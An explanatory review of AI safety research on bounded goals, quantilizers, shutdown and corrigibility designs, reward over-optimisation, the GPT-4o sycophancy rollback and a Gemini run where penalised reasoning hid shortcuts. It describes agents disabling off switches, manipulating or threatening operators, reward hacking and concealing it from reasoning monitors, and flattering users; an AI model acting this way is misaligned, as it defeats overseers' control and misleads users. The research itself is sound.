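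A satisficer wouldn't need the extra certainty, but it might build a tireless helper because that was an easy way to get the job done. Yudkowsky and Soares summarise this as "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." Having several goals doesn't obviously help either, since in the commenter's version the agent eats lunch while the copy builds the fortress.

Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, and claims only that set points are necessary for safety, not sufficient. But Pihlakas disputes that launching the copy has no downside. The agent is responsible for what the copy does, so any harm to the agent's other objectives should count against launching it. A properly built copy would also have those objectives, and would see diminishing returns in building ever thicker walls. And whoever ordered 100 paperclips probably means to collect them, so there is no reason to guard the bin forever.

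The last point is useful because designers can put an end date in a goal. An agent that must deliver 100 paperclips by Friday has no goal left to protect on Saturday, though it might still take extreme precautions on Thursday. The appeal to responsibility is weaker, because liability for a copy's actions restrains an agent only if the agent cares about the consequences of being liable. The claim that a properly built copy would share the agent's objectives also ignores the problem, since the agent in the example deliberately leaves part of itself out of the copy.

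Scoring the state of the world, regardless of who brought it about, does answer the objection. If the agent in the example counted the copy's effort as its own, each of the copy's precautions would also lower the agent's score by 0.001, and launching the copy would no longer raise that score. Likewise, if the agent has a set point for damage to its surroundings, a fortress that a copy builds scores as badly as one the agent builds itself.

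Bounded goals make such penalties much more effective. At 99.99% certainty, the lazy agent can gain at most 0.0001 points from any further action, so a penalty of 0.001 points for a side effect is enough to deter it. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible might gain billions of points from the same action, so no modest penalty would stop it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related argument that it is not enough to show that power would help an agent reach its goals. One must also show that the agent cares so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's complete disempowerment in exchange. An agent that wants only a red car has no reason to forgo a tiny gain in certainty, but several well-chosen set points would give it one.

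This defence works only if every want is bounded and the penalties cover whatever the extreme plan would damage. One unlimited want makes the possible gain unlimited again, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a single exception can undo the design. The designers also have to foresee which side effects to penalise, and the copy might cause one they missed.

Developers would then have to give a real system a goal that can be fully met. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that penalising a model for trying too hard would produce only "a surface patch", which would not last as the model became superintelligent and changed itself. They also doubt that companies would pay for it when persistent agents are more profitable. They base the first prediction on their view that pushing hard towards a goal is a simpler way to plan than pushing a little and then stopping.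 No experiment has yet tested that prediction on a superintelligence, but Pihlakas and colleagues give a reason for caution about present language models, which they found often drift away from set points they appear to understand.

Another commenter on Pihlakas's post likes the design for agents of roughly human ability that cannot make large numbers of copies of themselves. Under that restriction, the lazy agent could not rent a server, and its laziness might be enough to keep it safe. But this limit comes from outside the agent, so people would have to keep enforcing it as the agents became more capable.

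## Limits on search, and agents that accept being stopped

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that keeps its goal, even a badly written one, but chooses only among actions that people ordinarily take. If told to put 100 paperclips in a bin, such an agent would be unlikely to rent a server and launch a copy of itself to guard the bin, because almost no person given that task would do so. Other researchers have focused on the off switch and tried to design an agent that would have no reason to resist being turned off.

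### Picking from the best ordinary actions

Taylor named the design a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action, for instance how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of those at random. If the base distribution describes a person, the quantilizer behaves like that person when q is 100%. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-ranked action the person might take.

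*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a heap of apples that contains one rotten one. If there are 10,000 apples, someone who picks at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the rotten one. An agent that always takes the top-scoring apple might get it every time, if its scoring happens to favour rotten apples. A quantilizer with q at 1% shortlists the 100 top-scoring apples and picks one at random, so even if the rotten apple is on the shortlist, the chance of getting it is 1 in 100.

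The general proof takes two steps. The shortlist holds a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, so rescaling it to a total of 1 multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/q. If D(a) is the ordinary probability of action a, and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm c(a) that each action does, and adding up over all the actions, gives

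expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D) / q

If ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 0.0001 and q is 1%, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful or mention the harm in the goal. According to the forum post *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other strategy that keeps each action's probability to at most 1/q times its ordinary value does better on the stated goal.

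A quantilizer with q set to 1% can make a response at most 100 times more likely than it was in the starting model, however wrong the response's score is. The β penalty in human feedback training sets no such limit. If the reward model badly overrates a rare response, training can make that response a million times more likely.

The same limit applies to plans for getting help. If one person in a million would respond to the paperclip job by building a tireless copy, a quantilizer with q at 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. MIRI gives a version of this answer to the worry that satisficers might build maximisers, since building a maximiser isn't an ordinary thing to do.

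### Where the guarantee fails

The bound is only as good as the behaviour it starts from. Suppose that 2% of programmers with a stubborn bug switch off the test that detects it, and that an agent's goal is to make all tests pass. With q at 1%, the bound on the probability that the agent switches off the test is 0.02/0.01, or 200%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, this bound gives no protection, and every action on the shortlist may be switching off the test.

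*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. A generative model is one candidate, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned one as a natural way to build a quantilizer. But a language model trained on web text imitates scammers as well as careful engineers, so someone has to make the model's ordinary behaviour safe before using it as the trusted distribution.

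The proof also assumes that the only effects the goal leaves out are harms. Suppose that 1% of ordinary actions each do 100 points of hidden harm, another 1% each bring 100 points of hidden benefit, and the rest do neither. The harms and benefits of ordinary behaviour then cancel out on average, but if the harmful actions rank highest, a quantilizer with q at 1% will choose one every time. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only plain imitation has a guarantee when hidden effects can be good or bad without limit.

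Small risks also add up, as they do under a risk threshold, so 100 choices at the 0.01 bound can have a total expected harm of 1. The risk can grow faster when the harm comes from a combination of steps. Three choices, each up to 100 times likelier than usual, can make a particular sequence a million times likelier than usual, even though each step looks like something a person might do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of choices, on the assumption that the hidden harm is a penalty within the reward.

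Designers can avoid the build-up by applying the rule once, to a complete plan. The bound then covers the whole plan, but with q at 1%, the result is only roughly as good as a typical attempt from the best 1% of human attempts. That may be good enough for writing a report, but it won't cure a disease that not one human team in 100 would have cured.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method in three simulated games where the score didn't match what the designer wanted. A car that earned points for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. A hopping robot that earned points for leaning forward fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely.

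Quantilizers trained on recordings of human play did better than these maximisers in all three games, by the measure the designer cared about. With q at 1%, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the same recordings at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, and the best 1% is about four games.

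### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

A quantilizer can still go wrong, and its operators may then want to turn it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why an ordinary goal-seeking agent might prevent this. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it finishes its work and 0 if someone presses its off button first, with a 30% chance of a press. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 points on average. If disabling the button takes effort worth 1 point, that option is worth 9, so the agent disables it. Nearly any goal that the agent can pursue only while running gives the same result, even if the agent doesn't value its own existence.

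Some researchers have tried to show formally that most goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains that their models represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, so an agent that enters it loses every other option. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, researchers can swap its reward for being off with its reward for another state that the agent can keep returning to. The new function favours staying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. With nine such states, there are nine functions that favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown.

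Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this counting matters only if training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. An agent that has learnt not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, an agent trained to honour some shutdown requests may honour unfamiliar ones. This is a fair criticism of the counting argument, but it doesn't affect the 10-point example, because the agent's goal there is already fixed.

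The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, the agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

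Thorstad thinks that a shutdown request changes the situation, just as a dog may want to eat something foul but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. The request may tell the agent that carrying on is dangerous, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that respects people's wishes may count disobedience as bad in itself. Both arguments are reasonable for an agent that already cares about what people want. But operators most need the switch when training has gone wrong, and the agent may then not care about what people want. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested how seven existing models respond to such requests, while Thornley's result suggests that future agents should be designed to have no preference about whether anyone presses the button.

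### Paying an agent not to mind

One way to remove the preference is to compensate the agent. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A clever system would try to gain control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

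Soares and colleagues show that the reward for shutdown has to match the value of the agent's normal work exactly. Suppose that work is worth 10 points. If shutdown earns the agent 4 points, it has a reason to keep the button from being pressed, while 15 points would give it a reason to get someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. At 10 points it doesn't mind either way. But if it then wins a lottery that makes its normal work worth 1,000 points, 10 points for shutdown is far too low to keep it indifferent.

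The payment therefore has to keep up with the agent's expectations. Soares and colleagues use this rule:

- If nobody presses the button, the agent gets its normal score.
- If somebody presses it, the agent gets a score for shutting down properly, plus an adjustment f.
- f = E[normal score, given no press] − E[shutdown score, given a press]

The first part of f adds the score the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The agent then expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up even a tiny amount of normal score to make a press more or less likely. Once somebody has pressed the button, f no longer depends on what the agent does, so the agent maximises the shutdown score and shuts down.

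This rule has two serious faults. The first is that it gives the agent no reason to make the machines it builds obey a shutdown command. Suppose an agent is writing software to control cranes on a building site. Its normal score is 9 if the software halts the cranes on command, which takes extra work to write, and 10 if the software ignores the command. If someone presses the button and the cranes keep moving, the shutdown score is −1,000. But f is then 10 + 1,000, or 1,010, which brings the total back up to 10. The agent therefore writes software that ignores the command.

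The second fault is that the agent can gain by arranging for its button to be pressed after bad luck. In an example from *Corrigibility*, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. Because f would raise the score after a press to 10 as well, the agent builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might plan to do something destructive after bad luck so that people press it.

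*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews a later version, called causal indifference, that fixes part of this problem. This version calculates the compensating reward as if someone had set the instruction from outside, independently of events such as the coin toss. An agent built this way has a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid creating successors that ignore shutdown instructions. It still has no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may not know that they should press the button.

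Even an agent that obeys every instruction could make itself too dangerous to turn off, for example by taking over a hospital's ventilators. Carey and Everitt therefore also require that shutting the agent down never leave people worse off than some neutral level. As of 2023, they knew of no algorithm that gave an agent a reason to accept correction in all the plausible toy examples.

### Preferences only between courses of equal length

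Indifference requires two sums to balance exactly. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an agent that never compares the two sums. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is a course of events from the agent's start to its shutdown, and its length is the time before shutdown.

An agent that collects coins might prefer three coins to two when both courses of action last five steps, and two coins to one when both last two steps. But it would have no preference between three coins in five steps and one coin in two steps. Preferring more coins within a given length gives it a reason to work well, while having no preference between different lengths is meant to keep it from giving up anything to run for a longer or shorter time.

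Thornley's agent has no preference between long and short courses because it treats them as not comparable, rather than as equally good. If it rated both one coin in two steps and two coins in two steps as exactly equal to three coins in five steps, it would have to rate the first two as equal to each other, and would have no reason to collect the second coin. When the courses are not comparable, adding a small bonus to one doesn't make the agent prefer it. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent is neutral, meaning it never accepts a loss to shift probability between lengths.

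Thornley and colleagues train this behaviour with a reward scheme called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length. Suppose an agent plays a game ten times. Each game earns 1 point if the agent does as well as possible in the time it has chosen, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier game of the same length. The agent earns about 6.5 points if it plays ten short games, and about 8.2 if it plays five short games and five long ones. An agent that can't remember its earlier games does best by choosing the length at random, with equal chances.

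The researchers score neutrality by how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it ended up with.

Thornley et al. (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents on small grids, and the agents learnt to be both useful and neutral. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then used neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. On grids not seen in training, DReST agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained in the usual way, depending on the training algorithm. The team also fine-tuned two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reported that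 a fine-tuned model was maximally useful and nearly maximally neutral in new contexts.

A further test measured behavior closer to resisting shutdown. The language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened, a choice their training had not covered. Cullen and colleagues found that DReST training reduced the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the model's most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

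The second pair of figures looks much better than the first because language models choose partly at random. On nearly every prompt, the trained Qwen model was more likely to leave the shutdown time alone than to interfere, but it would still interfere about three times in ten. Developers could make it always take its most likely option, but DReST relies on random choice to keep an agent neutral between lengths. These results count against the view that rewards can't weaken resistance to shutdown, though the rewards came from a formula rather than human raters.

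Like a model that perfectly obeys OpenAI's shutdown rule, a fully successful POST agent would still wait for someone else to stop it.

### An agent whose goal is to be off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers put obstacles in the way and remove them in return for useful work. For example, they could lock the off button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code, and offer the agent access once it has finished its tasks. If it learns to break codes, the first thing it has reason to do is open the safe and turn itself off.

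The goal therefore works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Designers worried about an agent getting onto the internet could put the shutdown instructions on a website, and those worried about a robot escaping a locked room could put the button outside the door.

Shutdown also avoids the problem of the red car, because an agent that has shut down can't go on checking and guarding anything. An agent also can't easily be wrong about whether it has shut down. Borrowing from Descartes, Goldstein and Robinson argue that an agent that is still thinking can be certain that it isn't off.

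Training might instil a slightly different goal from the intended one. An agent rewarded for pressing an off button might come to value the pressing itself, and disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. An agent that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences for the time it was off. If an agent regarded all its copies as part of itself, it might try to destroy them all, along with anything else in the way.

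The best-known objection comes from Soares and colleagues, who expect such an agent to manipulate people into pressing the button. It could threaten to cause a blackout, or behave so badly that its operators had to shut it down. Their willingness to turn it off would then give it a reason to do harm.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would show the designers had built the obstacles badly, and that the designers could shut the agent down and try again. They also suggest a "slow shutdown" for agents that misbehave. The operators would cut the agent's computing power until it was almost off, leaving it too little to keep manipulating anyone or to speed up its own shutdown. If honest work led to shutdown in 10 hours and a threat led to it in 20, the agent would do better to work.

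This reply works only if the operators can carry out a slow shutdown while being threatened. They can do this if the agent only writes text in a laboratory, but if it already controls part of a power grid, they may prefer to meet its demand at once. Threatening people would then be the quickest way for it to reach its goal. Trying again is also an option only if people can recover from the first failure. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the objection might be decisive for a superintelligence, but don't think anyone could easily show this.

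### Evidence and performance

POST training has the strongest experimental support of these proposals, but the language models tested had only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. The tests were short and had the models choose among options. Carey's quantilizers played three simple games. Soares and colleagues analyzed utility indifference mathematically in a model with three time steps, and Goldstein and Robinson offer arguments without an experiment. None of these researchers has shown that any of these designs would make a highly capable agent leave its off switch alone when it is able to plan around it.

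They also differ in how they affect performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that making agents pursue their targets less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it weakens their planning everywhere. The report is more favourable towards training the model only on outcomes within a short horizon. The model then gets no reward for elaborate schemes whose benefits come later, and its performance on short tasks need not suffer. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, combining this with an overseer's approval avoided multi-step reward hacking in language model agents.

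In theory, utility indifference does not reduce an agent's performance while it is working. Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like a normal agent that believes nobody will press it. But an agent with that belief would not put effort into keeping its off switch working, which is why the crane software went wrong.

The reward lost under POST is harder to see because the usefulness score leaves it out. Thorstad describes a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. If the long game offers 100 coins and the short one offers 1, an ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects 100. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, but its usefulness score is perfect because it collects every coin available in the time it has. The number of coins it can lose this way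 has no limit. With two equally likely lengths, it loses at most half of what an ordinary agent would collect, but with ten equally likely lengths, it loses 90% if only the longest offers any coins.

How much this matters depends on the job. An assistant that answers questions rarely needs to keep itself running, but a robot vacuum cleaner has to interrupt its work to recharge. A strictly neutral vacuum cleaner would have no reason to recharge just to run for longer.

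The main drawback of shutdown-seeking agents is that they may find a way to turn themselves off before doing anything useful. Goldstein and Robinson suggest developing such agents first, using them to check that the development process is safe, and then switching to agents with other goals for ordinary use. This would mostly avoid the problem, but the agents in ordinary use would no longer have the tripwire.

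## Whether pursuing human approval harder eventually does harm

Quantilizers and short training horizons give up some performance for safety. This is worthwhile only if optimising an imperfect score harder eventually makes the results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work on over-optimisation starts from their experiment.

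Having people rate a model's answers at every stage of training would have taken far too many ratings, so the team used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained much smaller reward models on 90,000 of those judgements. They then optimized a language model's answers to score highly on one of the small models, the proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored the same answers. This set-up defines the gold score as the true reward.

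The researchers raised the proxy's score with reinforcement learning, as in ordinary human feedback training, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n needs no training, so a company can use it while a system is answering its users. For both methods, the researchers measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

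### The rise and fall of true reward

For best-of-n sampling, the true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Here a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors catch up. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and is back to zero at d = 10. Beyond that point the answers are worse than the starting model's, though the proxy's score is still going up. (These values only illustrate the shape. Reaching d = 5 would mean picking the best of about 200 billion answers.)

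For reinforcement learning, the curve was

R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this formula peaks at a d of about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later tried values up to 60,000.

Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in true reward. If the errors followed a bell curve, had the same spread as real quality and were unrelated to it, half of every gain in the score would be real, so true reward would grow more slowly than the score but never drop. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learnt from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is always better, and the language model keeps adding length after it stops helping.

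Other researchers have found similar curves with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and notes that the decline can begin before training has completed one pass through its data.

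Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion in the original, and they varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. More comparisons raised the peak, but very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of their number. If the gain followed that formula exactly, it would take a trillion comparisons to double the gain from 1,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the experiment is better evidence of sharply diminishing returns than of the exact formula.

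Neither experiment measures the error that arises when people's ratings differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention an example of this error, a robotic hand that learnt from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The gold model stands in for people's ratings, so its score can show only where the proxy fails to predict those ratings.

### The divergence penalty as a brake

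The reward model learnt from the starting model's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the β penalty therefore keeps the trained model's answers close to the kind that the reward model can judge.

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the effect of β. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers. The starting model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a rare third one 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model has a flaw that favours the rare answer, so it gives them scores of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Ideal training then has these results:

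| β | Share of rare answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while true quality rises and then falls. A developer who could see only the scores would choose the last row. Someone has to set β using information that isn't in the scores, so the penalty counts as an outside brake.

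The divergence penalty often works in practice. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared training that uses the penalty with training that has no reference model to stay close to. The penalised runs were stable, while the others were fragile and some over-optimised severely. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as ending training sooner. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

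The penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy's score as true quality plus an error, and shows that whether this happens depends on how often very large errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Wealth is heavy-tailed, because some people are a million times richer than average, while human height is light-tailed, because nobody is ten times as tall as average.

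Suppose one answer in x² is scored about x points too high. One answer in a million is then overrated by 1,000 points. A model that produces such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. If the answers are instead overrated by a million points, the model needs to produce them only once in 100,000 answers for the same gain, and the divergence drops to about 0.00015. However large the penalty weight β is, some model of this kind earns a high score with almost no penalty, and its answers are on average no better than before.

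Using rare, large errors to gain points with little divergence fails when the errors are light-tailed. If they follow a bell curve, for example, an error twice as large is so much rarer that using it to gain the same number of points roughly doubles the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty on divergence makes true quality rise without limit.

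The proof of the good result assumes that the errors are unrelated to true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice, and that quality has no upper limit. The proof of the bad result doesn't need the first assumption, but it shows only that such a model exists, and training may never find it. A reward with an upper limit, like the bounded goals discussed earlier, would rule out such a model.

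Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that one of the models badly overrated. A language model that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a divergence above 13, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two reward models, but it is little evidence about a score based on, say, an agent's profits, where a single bug could be worth millions.

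### Knowing where to stop

If developers knew where true reward peaks, they could stop training there. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a rule for when to stop in small simulated worlds, such as grids of squares. They trained agents on thousands of imperfect rewards, and true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Harm from optimizing an imperfect reward harder is therefore common but far from inevitable.

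Their explanation is geometric. It can be pictured as a hiker who wants to go north but has a faulty compass that points 60 degrees too far east. Following the compass still takes the hiker some way north, until the hiker meets a long wall running from northwest to southeast. The only way to make further progress by the compass is then to follow the wall southeast, away from the real goal. In the simulations, the walls are the limits on what an agent can do. A more accurate compass makes a wrong turn less likely.

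The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. For the hiker, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is about 0.87. Following the wall gives about 0.26 of the full rate, so the hiker should stop at the wall.

The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it also made agents stop when carrying on would have been fine. These early stops lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the simulated world. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection. The value of θ can't be worked out from the proxy alone, so Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward.

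In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation of a general-purpose AI system will start to do harm. They draw on mathematical results by El-Mhamdi and colleagues about the gap between a proxy and the true goal. Optimising the proxy remains useful if large gaps are rarer than large values of the goal, but can become useless or harmful if they are more common. To know which case applies, developers would need a mathematical description of the true goal, and if they had one, they wouldn't need the proxy. Maier and colleagues conclude that harm is a plausible default and that developers need "a principled limit" on optimisation.

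The mathematical results hold for particular families of distributions in the limit of extreme optimisation, and they don't establish that any real training run is close to that limit. Being unable to rule out the harmful case also isn't much of a reason to treat it as the default. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but nobody can measure that margin because nobody can locate the point where further optimisation becomes harmful.

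Developers can still look for the peak during training by pausing, having careful raters examine a sample of answers, and returning to an earlier version if quality has dropped. Aouad and colleagues also give a rough guide for setting the limit beforehand, which is to let the divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, 1% of them relevant to any given prompt, that comes to about 8. But their theory assumes the quality of answers follows a bell curve, and the share of relevant comparisons is a simplification that nobody has measured directly.

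Experience with one model may not apply to another. In the *Failure Modes* experiments without a reference model, models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters diverged increasingly without immediately collapsing. A 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same family over-optimised severely at similar divergences, which no one could have predicted from the smallest and largest models alone.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. Developers could use it to notice a bad trait while it is still growing, if they have thought to measure that trait.

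### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, without measuring flattery closely enough. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model went too far in pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

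The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the release checks tested for flattery, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

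The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version. Employees stopped the update by looking at the results and overruling the ratings.

This is good evidence that approval can rise while the result gets worse. It is weaker evidence for the curves that Gao and colleagues found, because OpenAI changed the mix of rewards as well as training the model on it. A model can get worse because developers train it too hard on the same proxy or because they switch to a worse one, and OpenAI hasn't published measurements that would distinguish between these causes.

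The case also shows a kind of error that a gold reward model can't reveal. If users like flattery, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will favour it too. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Someone who enjoys hearing that quitting their job is a brilliant idea may give that answer a thumbs-up long before they learn whether quitting was a good decision.

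### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Developers might try to prevent this by penalising bad behaviour whenever they see signs of it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a case at Google where such a penalty backfired. The penalty was for taking shortcuts (reward hacking), but it was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

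Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase applies to shortcuts as a whole, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

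In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model's silence about them in the other run. The run was small and Google didn't use it for any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

The penalty didn't come from human raters, but raters who mark down the misbehavior they can see would create the same pressure. When the model talked about shortcuts, that was a useful sign it was taking them, until training penalized it for saying so. The damage is also worse than in the flattery case, because ChatGPT's users could at least see that it was flattering them, while people who read a model's reasoning to decide when to step in would have had less and less to go on.

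### Moving the peak outward

Defenders of feedback can accept all of this and answer that developers don't have to keep using the same flawed proxy. They can collect fresh ratings of the trained model's answers, train a new reward model on them, and continue from there. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve. If the model covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, its true reward is

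R(d) = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, one round peaks at a d of about 2.7 and a reward of about 1.4. With four rounds, both values are four times as large, at about 10.9 and 5.4. This is a large improvement, but the reward still falls beyond the new peak. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to break down if the rounds become too short. Repeated rounds also require people to keep supplying good ratings, and in GPT-4o's case, fresh ratings from users were part of the problem.

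Better reward models also help. In the original experiment, b shrank steadily as the proxy got bigger. In the reinforcement learning example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 2.7 to about 4.5. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews other improvements, such as letting the reward model reason before scoring, or training several reward models and using their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Aouad and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that such groups of models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

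A proxy that accounts for uncertainty could, in principle, have its own stopping point. The proof by Aouad and colleagues uses a proxy that scores each answer by its expected true quality, given the ratings. An answer that no rater has compared with anything gets only an average score, so optimizing for the score doesn't push a model toward it. The score matches the true reward on average no matter how hard a model is optimized for it, and further optimization eventually stops helping but never does harm.

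A system can therefore pursue some proxies as hard as possible without doing harm. But this proxy depends on a correct description of how quality varies among answers and how ratings relate to quality. If the description leaves out raters' taste for flattery, training several reward models and comparing their scores won't expose the mistake, because they will all learn the same preference from the same ratings.

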